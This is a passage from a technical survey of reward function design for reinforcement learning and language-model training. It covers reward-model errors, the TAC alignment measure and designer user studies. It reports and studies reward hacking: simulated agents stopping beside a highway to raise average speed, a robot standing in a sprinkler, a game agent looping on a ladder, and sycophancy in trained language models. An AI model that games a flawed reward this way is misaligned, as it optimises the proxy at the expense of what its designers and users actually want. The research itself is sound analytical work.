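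The study did not group conversations by overall quality. It found more disagreement when the conversation people chose had a clear fault, such as sexually explicit content or a breach of privacy, or when the one they rejected seemed harmless or well written. Such labels could come from a choice between two bad replies or from a misclick, so the 26% figure cannot show whether errors are concentrated among weak or strong outputs.

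Close calls and bad labels probably don't explain every error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained one reward model in the usual way and another on data that also recorded how strongly people preferred one answer. On the original RewardBench, the usual model made 433 errors, in which it scored the rejected answer 3.8 points higher on average and as much as 20 points higher in some cases. The other model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 points and none above 2.5. The gaps are hard to compare exactly because the two models may use different score scales, but the usual model clearly scored some rejected answers much higher than the preferred ones.

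### Searching for misjudged answers

A fixed benchmark can only find errors in the answers it contains. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which generates new answers to expose errors in a particular reward model. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model already tuned to human preferences. At each step, it picks one of that model's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text readable. The search succeeds if the finished answer is still good but scores below the bad answer in the original pair.

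REFORM finds bad answers with high scores in the opposite way, by using a language model trained on reversed preferences and picking continuations that raise the score. Pathmanathan and Huang tested both searches on reward models built from Mistral 7B, using two data sets about helpful and harmless answers. A separate language model checked whether the generated answers were good or bad as intended.

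Random changes to the text, and prompts asking a language model to alter particular attributes, found bad answers with high scores about as well as REFORM did, but were much less successful at finding good answers with low scores. A designer who tests a reward model only with such simple methods might therefore conclude that it fails mainly on bad answers. REFORM shows that both kinds of error exist, but because it searches for errors deliberately, it doesn't measure how often either occurs in ordinary use.

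The same answers can help repair the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs they considered most influential, kept those the reward model misranked, and retrained it with the correct labels. On average, the retrained model's accuracy fell less when they made answers longer, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put them in capitals. It remained about as accurate as before on unaltered answers.

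### Why learned rewards may fail in different places

A hand-written reward function applies the same few numbers everywhere, including in situations its designer never considered. A learned reward model is reliable only where its training pairs were informative. Excellent answers are rare in samples from an ordinary language model, so the training data may contain few pairs that compare a very good answer with an excellent one. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from stronger models to the training data of a Bradley–Terry reward model, but this did not make it a better reward signal for training.

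The training data can also lack unusual bad answers. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) reports that when a language model's output is more random, it produces more incorrect answers of rare kinds, which reward models are worse at distinguishing from correct ones. Gaps in the training data could therefore cause more errors at both ends of the quality range than in the middle.

The labels also add errors, mainly on close pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators to measure how strongly people preferred an answer. A reward model given this information matched the usual method's final result on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own statements about the strength of their preferences helped much less, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Disagreement between annotators thus seems to indicate how close two answers are. If strong answers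 tend to be closer together than weak ones, their labels will also be noisier. A thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty has no such noise, and it is more likely to misrank poor runs.

Errors in a learned reward model are also harder to trace. In Hungry-Thirsty, the four rewards alone show which pairs of runs a thirst penalty will reverse. Revel and colleagues had to estimate what their reward model rewarded by comparing its scores with 19 features of the text. Harmlessness raised the score by 2.09 points and eloquence by 0.81, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Rewriting conversations in a more positive tone often made the scores disagree more with people's preferences. An error that depends on tone can affect a good answer as easily as a bad one, and no single weight in the reward model controls it.

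## Which ranking errors change what an agent learns

Two reward functions can misorder the same number of trajectory pairs and still produce very different agents. Ranking a poor trajectory above a good one is usually the most harmful error, because the agent can then get more reward by behaving worse. Misordering two poor trajectories mainly slows early learning, although the delay can be long. Misordering two good ones may leave the agent with the second-best way of doing the task.

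### Three kinds of error

Suppose a passenger prefers a smooth drive to a jerky one, a jerky drive to a parked car, and a parked car to a crash. Both drives are good, and the other two outcomes are poor. The table shows four reward functions that change this order, and what the agent does under each if training finds the highest-return behaviour.

| Order under the reward function | Error | TAC, all pairs | TAC, poor pair only | Final behaviour |
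|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, jerky, crash, parked | Misorders two poor outcomes | 0.67 | −1 | Smooth drive |
| Jerky, smooth, parked, crash | Misorders two good outcomes | 0.67 | 1 | Jerky drive |
| Smooth, parked, jerky, crash | Ranks a poor outcome above one good one | 0.67 | 1 | Smooth drive |
| Parked, smooth, jerky, crash | Ranks a poor outcome above both good ones | 0.33 | 1 | Parked car |

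A designer who compared only the two poor outcomes would reject the reward function in the top row, which still produces a smooth drive, and accept the one in the bottom row, which leaves the car parked. Leaving the car parked is reward hacking, which a designer cannot detect by comparing scores within a single band.

Ranking a parked car above a jerky drive does not always lead to hacking, since a smooth drive may still have the highest return. The error would matter if roadworks ruled out a smooth drive, because the agent would then stay parked instead of driving jerkily.

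This classification needs a line between poor and good behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy as that line. This is an existing policy that is usually mediocre but safe, such as ordinary human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the designed reward does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. The definition also requires the two rewards to be positively correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. Without that condition, optimising a reward function that reversed the objective would count as reward hacking, although nobody would consider that function a reasonable proxy.

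### Why errors among poor trajectories matter early

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses how reward errors affect policy gradient methods, which change a policy in small steps that raise its expected reward. Its theory treats a complete answer from a language model as a single choice from a finite list. Each option y has a score, and the policy picks it with probability proportional to e raised to that score. In the simplest case, where learning about one option has no direct effect on the scores of the others, the score changes at the rate

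π(y) × [r(y) − V]

Here π(y) is the option's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. An option's score rises if its reward is above V and falls if it is below. Scores change fastest for the options the policy chooses most often.

The same formula applies to a beginner in the earlier driving example, where one designer gave a parked car a return of 0 and another gave it −60. Suppose the beginner crashes 70% of the time, stays parked 29% and completes a safe drive 1%.

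| Outcome | Probability | Return | Change in score | Return with parking penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 1% | 10 | +0.4 | 10 | +0.6 |
| Parked car | 29% | 0 | +10.1 | −60 | −2.2 |
| Crash | 70% | −50 | −10.6 | −50 | +1.6 |

The safe drive is too rare to have much influence yet, so the parking penalty raises the score of crashing.

This lasts only until parking is less than six times as common as safe driving. The average return under the penalised reward then rises above −50, and crashes begin to lose score too.

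### Errors that make little difference

An error is usually harmless if the misjudged option's reward is below the policy's average reward at the start of training. With exact gradients the average never falls, so the option stays below it and its score drops, whether its reward is slightly or far below the average. Two poor trajectories can therefore swap places without much effect if both are below average. An untrained agent's average is low, so fewer poor trajectories fall below it and fewer errors among them are harmless.

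There are two exceptions. If the underrated option is actually the best one, the agent doesn't learn to choose it. When options share features, learning about one also changes the scores of others, so a low-reward option may become more likely because it resembles a high-reward one.

Errors on options that the initial policy rarely chooses can also be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that two policies, one trained on the true reward and the other on a reward that is wrong only for such options, stay close for a given training time T. The distance between them is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of options. It stays below ε if the misjudged options start with a combined probability of at most

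2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The proof does not rely on the agent failing to sample these options. Even with exact gradients, an option's influence is proportional to its probability.

However, the guarantee weakens quickly with training time. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2, B = 1 and T = 1, it applies only if the misjudged options have a combined probability of at most about one in 2.2 million. Doubling T lowers this limit to about one in 49 billion. Larger errors may be tolerable in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the condition gives no reason to expect a rare error to stay harmless through long training.

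### How a mediocre option can hold up learning

A policy can shift toward a mediocre option even when the reward function is exactly right. Suppose the best option has a reward of 1, a mediocre option 0.8 and a bad option −1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 93% and 6%. The average reward is 0.694, which the best option exceeds by 0.306 and the mediocre option by 0.106. But the policy chooses the mediocre option 93 times as often, so that option's score rises about 32 times as fast.

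Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best option becomes less likely even though its score is rising. At the start, its probability falls at a relative rate of about 8% per unit of training time. As the policy settles on the mediocre option, the average reward approaches 0.8 and learning almost stops. The best option still earns more than the average reward, but it is so rare that its score hardly changes.

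If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre option −1 as well, only the best option is above average, so its probability rises from the start, at a relative rate of about 4%. This reward function's TAC is 0.82 instead of 1 because it ties two options that the objective ranks differently, but the agent learns the best behaviour sooner.

The main theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* makes this precise for options that share no features. Let p be the initial probability of the best option, and suppose that p is small enough and the mediocre option is much more likely. Training on the true reward then takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) to get close to the best result, while training on the reward that underrates the mediocre option takes at most a constant times p^(−1). The difference in training time grows without bound as p approaches zero.

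Although the delay can be arbitrarily long, the ratio between the bounds grows only as p^(−1/13). Ignoring the constants, p has to shrink by a factor of ten trillion for the guaranteed ratio to grow tenfold. The actual ratio may be larger, since the theorem gives only a lower bound for one time and an upper bound for the other. In simulations with the same three rewards, the delay grew as the best option became rarer.

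The delay can grow or disappear depending on how similar the options are. If the best and mediocre options have opposing features, learning the mediocre one pushes the agent away from the best one, possibly permanently. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre one can help, and the agent may even need that reward to reach the best one. An agent learning to drive smoothly might benefit from a reward for jerky driving, which uses many of the same skills, but not from a reward for staying parked.

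*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the delay can be severe even when the best option is common at the start. In its example, the initial policy chooses the best option at least one time in six. Training on the correct reward initially makes that option exponentially rare, while the average reward keeps rising. Getting within ε of the maximum reward then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

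A penalty for moving away from the initial policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the agent reach a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the best option from becoming rare. Huang and colleagues prove that regularly resetting the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy helps, since the agent then improves through a series of small, strongly restrained steps. Their failure case is a worst case, so it does not show how often ordinary training stalls this way.

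The same mechanism makes some errors among poor options harmful. Suppose a reward function gives a bad option a reward above the policy's average but below the best option's reward. If the policy initially chooses the bad option much more often than the best one, it can settle on the bad option for a long time. The best option still ranks first, so an agent with unlimited training would find it, but one with limited training may finish with the bad option.

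### Tests on language models

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests these ideas by changing how pairwise accuracy counts errors. The modified measure ignores a misranking if every rejected answer has a reward below the language model's average for that prompt. The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and repeated every run three times. They measured improvement with another reward model, which stood in for the true reward.

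The modified accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with improvement was below 0.4 and in some settings negative, so the theory explains only a small part of why some reward models train better language models than others. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, although the theory implies that errors on them matter less. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, the benchmark described earlier, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

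A second experiment tested whether to reward partly correct answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two writing constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial rewards could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both reward functions tended to work well.

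Initial difficulty did not reliably predict the result, though. In some cases where the constraints differed greatly in difficulty, the model quickly learned to satisfy both with partial rewards but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. A model that almost never succeeds completely has little to learn from an all-or-nothing reward.

The theory also leaves out much of what happens in tasks like Hungry-Thirsty. It assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and one reward for a complete output. A Hungry-Thirsty agent makes 200 decisions in a run, and its action on one step affects its later choices. The argument about average rewards should still roughly apply, but nobody has shown that the theorems do.

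### Small average errors and bad policies

A reward function can be accurate for nearly everything an agent currently does and still lead to a bad policy. Training makes trajectories with high designed returns more common, including any that the reward function overrates. A low average error on current behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is accurate for behaviour that training will make common.

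*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. A language model produces either a good output, with a true reward of 0, or one of several bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The designed reward is also 0 for the good output but is positive for the bad ones. Training multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr), where r is its designed reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation.

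If bad outputs make up 0.1% of the total before training and have a designed reward of 1, the mean squared error of the designed reward is only 0.004.

| β | Bad outputs after training | Average designed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The designed reward improves at every step while the true reward gets worse. An error in ranking two bad outputs can be larger on average without causing this harm. Suppose half of the bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and the other half −5, and the designed reward swaps these values. The mean squared error is 0.016, four times as large as before. But both kinds still rank below the good output, and at β = 10 they make up only about one output in 44 million.

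Looking at typical outputs is unlikely to reveal the dangerous error. If an expert checks 500 outputs from the untrained model, there is a 61% chance that none of them is bad, and the designed reward would appear perfect. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Dandapanthula and colleagues found that correcting the reward with labels on typical outputs left the reward hacking in place, while labeling outputs that training might make common reduced it.

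They also prove a bound on regret, measured here as the loss in true reward after including the penalty for moving away from the original model. It is at most

(β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

where h is the true reward, r is the reward used for training, and Var(h − r) is the variance of the error on the checked sample. C is the coverage factor, which measures how much more common training can make an output than it was in that sample. In the example with β = 10, C is about 957, because bad outputs go from 0.1% to nearly 96%. The bound is therefore about 19, although the variance is only 0.004. The actual regret is about 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it shows how a tiny error in the sample can become a large one after training.

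This result is compatible with the finding that errors on rare options are nearly harmless, because the two apply to different amounts of training. The guarantee in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* covers a limited training time, while Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training reaches the best policy for the chosen β. A stronger optimiser can make a rare, overrated output common, which a short run may never do.

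### A small reward for a means

The three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, described earlier, shows how a small change in one reward can turn an error between two poor behaviours into reward hacking. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of moving from the common state to the intermediate state, and reaching the goal is worth 100. It can repeat the whole cycle, wait forever in the common state, or stay forever in the intermediate state. The cycle has these average frequencies:

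- common state: 1/1.02, or about 98% of steps
- intermediate state: 0.01/1.02, or about 1%
- goal state: 0.01/1.02, or about 1%

The table gives the average reward per step for each behaviour. One row uses the true reward function, which gives −1 for the intermediate state. The other two rows use designed reward functions that differ from the true one only in that value.

| Reward for the intermediate state | Repeating the cycle | Waiting | Staying in the intermediate state | Error |
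|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | 0.97 | 0 | −1 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | Misorders two poor behaviours |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0 | 5 | Ranks a poor behaviour above the good one |

The agent still learns to repeat the cycle when the reward is 0.5, but it stays in the intermediate state when the reward is 5. The switch happens at about 0.99, so the agent fails completely even if a designer gives the intermediate state only 1% of the reward for the goal. The earlier bonus of one twentieth of the goal's value causes failure whenever the chance of leaving the common state is below 1/19.

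Learning the reward from people's preferences can cause the same failure. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and choose by where each move is likely to lead. If the learning method assumes they choose by immediate reward, it learns each state's long-term value and treats it as a reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with a 1% chance of leaving the common state, this ruins the policy whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01, barely more than the penalty for getting there.

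They point to a similar result in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues had trained it on a learned reward function that also rewarded progress towards the key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder and collected that reward indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

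### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and games

In 2022, researchers had many separate examples of reward hacking but little systematic evidence about when it happens. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments with nine flawed reward functions. They varied the size of the neural networks and, in some cases, the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. With five of the nine reward functions, true performance got worse as the networks grew.

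In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a side road, and the agent controls some of them. The objective was to keep travel times short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the cars on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop at the side of the highway and never merge. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the stopped cars never completed their trips. The reward function ranked this poor result above a good one, but only the larger networks learned to exploit this error.

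In the pandemic task, the agent chose how strict social restrictions should be. The objective balanced health, the economy and political cost, but the designed reward left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before many infections were visible, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This policy does well on health and the economy and is poor only because of its political cost. If the stakeholder cares enough about that cost, the designed reward ranks a poor policy above a good one; otherwise, the error may only affect the order of two acceptable policies.

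The third environment simulated a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin the agent controlled. Pan and colleagues used medical risk as the designed reward and treatment cost as the objective, taking the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the medical risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. Whether the resulting treatment is poor depends heavily on this choice of objective. A patient with good insurance might consider it the better treatment, and then there would be no error in the reward function.

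The last environment was *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which a plane scores points by destroying enemies. One designed reward encouraged the agent to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so the true score rose too, even though this reward seems badly misaligned with it. A few agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while time kept running, and those runs are a clear case of a poor trajectory outranking good ones.

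In four of the five failures, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. A designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. The agents were small by today's standards, so the sizes at which they changed are of historical interest.

Laidlaw and colleagues later replaced *Riverraid* in this set of environments with a small grid world that other researchers had introduced in 2017. A robot there should water tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. They also reversed the insulin task, so that the designed reward favours low cost and the objective is the patient's health. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the trained agent in the pandemic task as keeping restrictions high even when few people are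 infected.

The table gives the true reward of three policies in each environment. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Fault in the designed reward | Reference policy | Trained on the designed reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
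| Insulin | Puts cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | Rewards the appearance of watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four environments, training on the designed reward produced a policy worse than the reference policy, so the designed reward ranked a poor policy above an acceptable one. Penalizing the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy produced better results than the reference in every environment, though the best result in the pandemic task was only −10.24. The penalty limits how far the agent can exploit the wrong ranking but leaves the ranking unchanged.

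Checking only whether the designed and true rewards were positively correlated would have missed most of these faults. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation on the reference policy's behaviour in every environment. Pan and colleagues had measured the correlation on 30 runs from agents early in training and again from trained agents. The correlation was usually lower after training but still positive, even for several reward functions that the agents had hacked. Only the traffic reward based on average speed had a negative correlation.

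## Revising a reward function by hand

Most designers revise a reward function by trial and error. They train an agent on it, watch the agent, change some numbers and train again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward function this way. To judge the reward function, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric, but only two scored example trajectories. Thirteen had changed the reward function because learning had stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

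An agent's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward, so a designer who changes only the reward may be compensating for a bad algorithm setting.

### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested how well reward functions carry over from one training set-up to another. They took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of every action in every state. They ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the estimates) and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. For 107 functions written by people, tau between the rankings from different learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

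Results from ten agents per function are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The largest differences were real, though, because they remained when the researchers trained 1,000 more agents on each of the functions involved. Agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 47 non-hungry steps per run with a discount factor of 0.8, but 6 with 0.99. The function [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] worked well at 0.99, averaging about 50 steps, and failed at 0.5, averaging 5. Changing the discount factor also changes how a reward function ranks trajectories, so learning doesn't explain all of these differences.

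The reward function [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] transferred across settings better than most. Without discounting, it ranks 200-step runs exactly as the task metric does. The table compares it with the function that did best in the original search at each setting.

| Setting | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | Best function from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 49 steps | The same function |
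| Discount factor 0.8 | 54 | 44 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 50 | 49 |
| Higher learning rate (0.25 instead of 0.05) | 27 | 38 |

The task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was also the best of the 107 human-written functions for two of the four algorithms. The comparisons are few, but they suggest that an aligned reward function is a safer choice when the algorithm may change.

### What thirty designers did

The human-written functions came from the 30-person study mentioned earlier, in which most participants were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the four rewards, an algorithm and its settings. Their screens showed plots of the task metric and the return under their own reward function, along with a map of where the agent spent its time. The ten people with the best agents received a bonus. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions.

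To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. They used three algorithms with fixed settings. For 15 of the 22, an earlier function beat the final one by more than 20,000 non-hungry steps over 5,000 training runs with at least one algorithm. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 28 non-hungry steps per run with one of the algorithms, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2.

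The researchers say these 15 people (68%) overfitted their rewards, but their test for overfitting is easy to meet. A margin of 20,000 is only four steps per run, and each participant had several chances to exceed it. The test also counts people who chose badly even for the algorithm they were using.

Most participants set each reward by how good or bad the condition seemed in itself. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and knowing this did not always help. One person warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water", yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that condition. Under this function, the drinking run described earlier has a return of 90.1 and the commuting run 85.0. A designer can find this sort of error in a minute, without training, by adding up the rewards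 for a few imagined runs.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Two user studies tested whether TAC helps people with this work. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two Hungry-Thirsty reward functions. They could watch the twelve runs described earlier and see their ranking. Each person worked under three conditions: with only the reward functions, with each function's TAC as well, and with a chart that also showed where the rankings differed. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the task metric.

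| Information given | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With TAC and chart | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. When given only the reward functions, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing. Three participants chose correctly every time without TAC. People also seemed to decide faster with TAC, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the times don't include ranking the runs.

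The study gave TAC favourable conditions. The expert's ranking really came from the task metric, which also decided which choices were correct. The choices were also clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs that the paper lists, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two non-hungry steps. In all 12, the better function gave the lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so a participant who knew that one rule could have scored 100% without TAC.

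### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should touch down between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features: progress towards the pad; changes in speed, tilt and leg contact; use of the side and main engines; crashing; and landing safely.

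One researcher acted as the expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs, using only the videos. Participants watched 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair, so they could check which pairs the function ranked correctly. Six participants also saw the TAC score, and the other five were the control group. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward function and measured how often the agents touched down on the pad.

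| Group | TAC | Success rate | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Control | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it (p = 0.042, one-sided). People who saw TAC also reported about 30% less workload. But only one person in the control group had any success, and if one more had matched that person's result, the p-value would have been about 0.13. Tuning remained laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without it.

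A higher TAC did not reliably mean a better agent. One person's reward function scored 0.62 and its agent succeeded every time, while another person's scored 0.68 and its agent never succeeded. The function that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent had no reward to learn from until it landed safely by luck.

When both clips showed a failed landing, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. That preference is reasonable for runs that were bound to fail. But nearly all of an agent's runs fail early in training, so a reward function that follows these labels could teach the agent to crash quickly before it has learned to land.

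### A procedure by quality band

A full round of revision using separate scores for each quality band could go as follows.

1. Collect runs from partly trained agents, and add a few from an agent trained on the current reward function. Set half of each kind aside.
2. Rank the runs by the stakeholder's preferences or a task metric, and divide them into quality bands.
3. Score the reward function within each band and between bands, using only the runs that are not set aside.
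4. List the discordant pairs, starting with poor runs that outrank good ones.
5. In each pair, calculate how much each feature adds to the difference in return.
6. Change the weight that causes the most important errors.
7. Score the new function on the runs set aside earlier.
8. Train an agent on it, rank some of the agent's runs, add them to the sample and repeat from step 3.

The first errors to fix are poor runs ranked above good ones, because these can lead to reward hacking. After that, ranking errors among poor runs matter more if training stalls or if the agent learns while doing the real task. Ranking errors among good runs matter more if early failures happen in a simulator, where they do little harm, and the agent already does the task.

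Both user studies tested only overall TAC scores, so there is no direct evidence that working by bands leads to better reward functions. The procedure also takes more of the stakeholder's time, because each newly trained agent produces more runs to rank.

### Correcting one reward function

In the earlier example, the function [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] misranked runs A and B, both of which were poor. Adding the drinking and commuting runs exposes a more serious error. The table shows each run's undiscounted return under the original function and two revisions.

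| Run | Non-hungry steps | [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | [−0.8, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | [−0.05, −0.05, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good C | 90 | 70.25 | 73.25 | 84.5 |
| Good D | 66 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 59.3 |
| Commuting | 40 | −30 | −18 | 32 |
| Poor A | 2 | −150.4 | −120.4 | −7.9 |
| Poor B | 0 | −29 | −25 | −10 |
| Drinking | 0 | −27.1 | −23.5 | −10 |
| **TAC** | | **0.41** | **0.69** | **1.00** |

The original function ranks both B and the drinking run, in which the agent never eats, above the commuting run, in which it eats 40 times. Those are the errors to correct first.

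Comparing the commuting run with the drinking run condition by condition shows the cause. The commuting agent spends 42 more steps both hungry and thirsty, and each earns 0.95 less than a step when it is only hungry, for a loss of 39.9. It gains 37.8 from 36 steps when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, and loses another 0.8 on the four steps when it is only thirsty. Its return is therefore 2.9 lower, and nearly all of the loss comes from the thirst penalty.

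Raising the first number from −1 to −0.8 moves the commuting run above both of the others. A is still in the wrong order relative to B and the drinking run. A designer who believes a thirst penalty helps a beginner could reasonably stop here, because the remaining errors are all among poor runs.

Correcting the ranking of A and B takes a much larger change. The two runs differ far more in thirst than in eating, so the first number has to rise above about −0.066. It is simpler to give both hungry conditions the same value, −0.05. Thirst then no longer affects a hungry agent's return, and A ranks above B.

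With only that change, the reward function ranks all six runs correctly, but it could still misrank a new pair. Suppose one agent eats once and becomes thirsty on the same step, while another never eats. The first agent does better because it spends one more step not hungry, but it receives −0.25 for that step instead of −0.05, so its return is 0.2 lower. Giving both non-hungry conditions the value 1 corrects this too.

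The result, [−0.05, −0.05, 1, 1], is the Hungry-Thirsty task metric multiplied by 1.05, with 0.05 subtracted on every step, so the designer could have started from the metric. When a task has no metric, it is harder to tell when the reward function is finished, and the designer has to stop when the scores on set-aside runs no longer improve.

### Aligned rewards that train badly

A perfect score does not mean that training will go well. The agents that Muslimani and colleagues trained on the aligned function [0, 0, 10, 10] averaged about 50 non-hungry steps, roughly half of the optimum. Those trained on another aligned function, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], averaged 52, with a standard deviation of 37. These were still the two best results in the study. The averages include learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05, so poor settings may account for much of the shortfall.

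The less aligned of two reward functions can even be the better one to train on. The weight w, defined earlier, is the number of non-hungry steps worth as much under a reward function as avoiding one step of hunger and thirst. It is 0.31 for [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] and 0.90 for [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1]. Leaving aside discounting and the rare steps on which an agent is only thirsty, a larger w can only add discordant pairs, so the first function should be at least as well aligned as the second. But agents trained on the first averaged 1.6 non-hungry steps, while agents trained on the second averaged 37.5. The study never paired these two functions, but if it had, TAC would probably have favoured the first.

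The likely reason is the positive reward for being only hungry. Many algorithms start with an estimated value of zero for every action. If an agent at the water then receives 0.2 on most steps, drinking soon looks better than anything it has not tried, and it rarely explores further. A reward of −0.05 would instead make untried actions look better, so the agent would keep exploring. The results fit this explanation: agents averaged fewer than two non-hungry steps under every function in the study with a positive reward for being only hungry, and about 30 or more under all the others.

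A designer could test the explanation by subtracting 0.25 from all four numbers in [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1]. The result, [−0.3, −0.05, 0.75, 0.75], ranks 200-step runs in the same order. If agents trained with it learn to eat, the original problem was exploration rather than the ranking.

### Keeping guidance separate

Shaping, or adding rewards that guide learning, can help when an agent learns poorly from an aligned reward function. Knox recommends starting with an aligned reward function that has no shaping. It should measure outcomes instead of prescribing how to achieve them, and its return should have a plain meaning, such as the time taken or the chance of winning. The designer can then add a separate shaping function if necessary. Booth and colleagues similarly advise defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

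In Hungry-Thirsty, the unshaped function could be the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. To encourage drinking, a designer could use potential-based shaping with a potential of 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent then receives these extra rewards:

- 0.495 when it stops being thirsty
- −0.5 when it becomes thirsty
- −0.005 for each step on which it stays free of thirst
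- 0 for each step on which it stays thirsty

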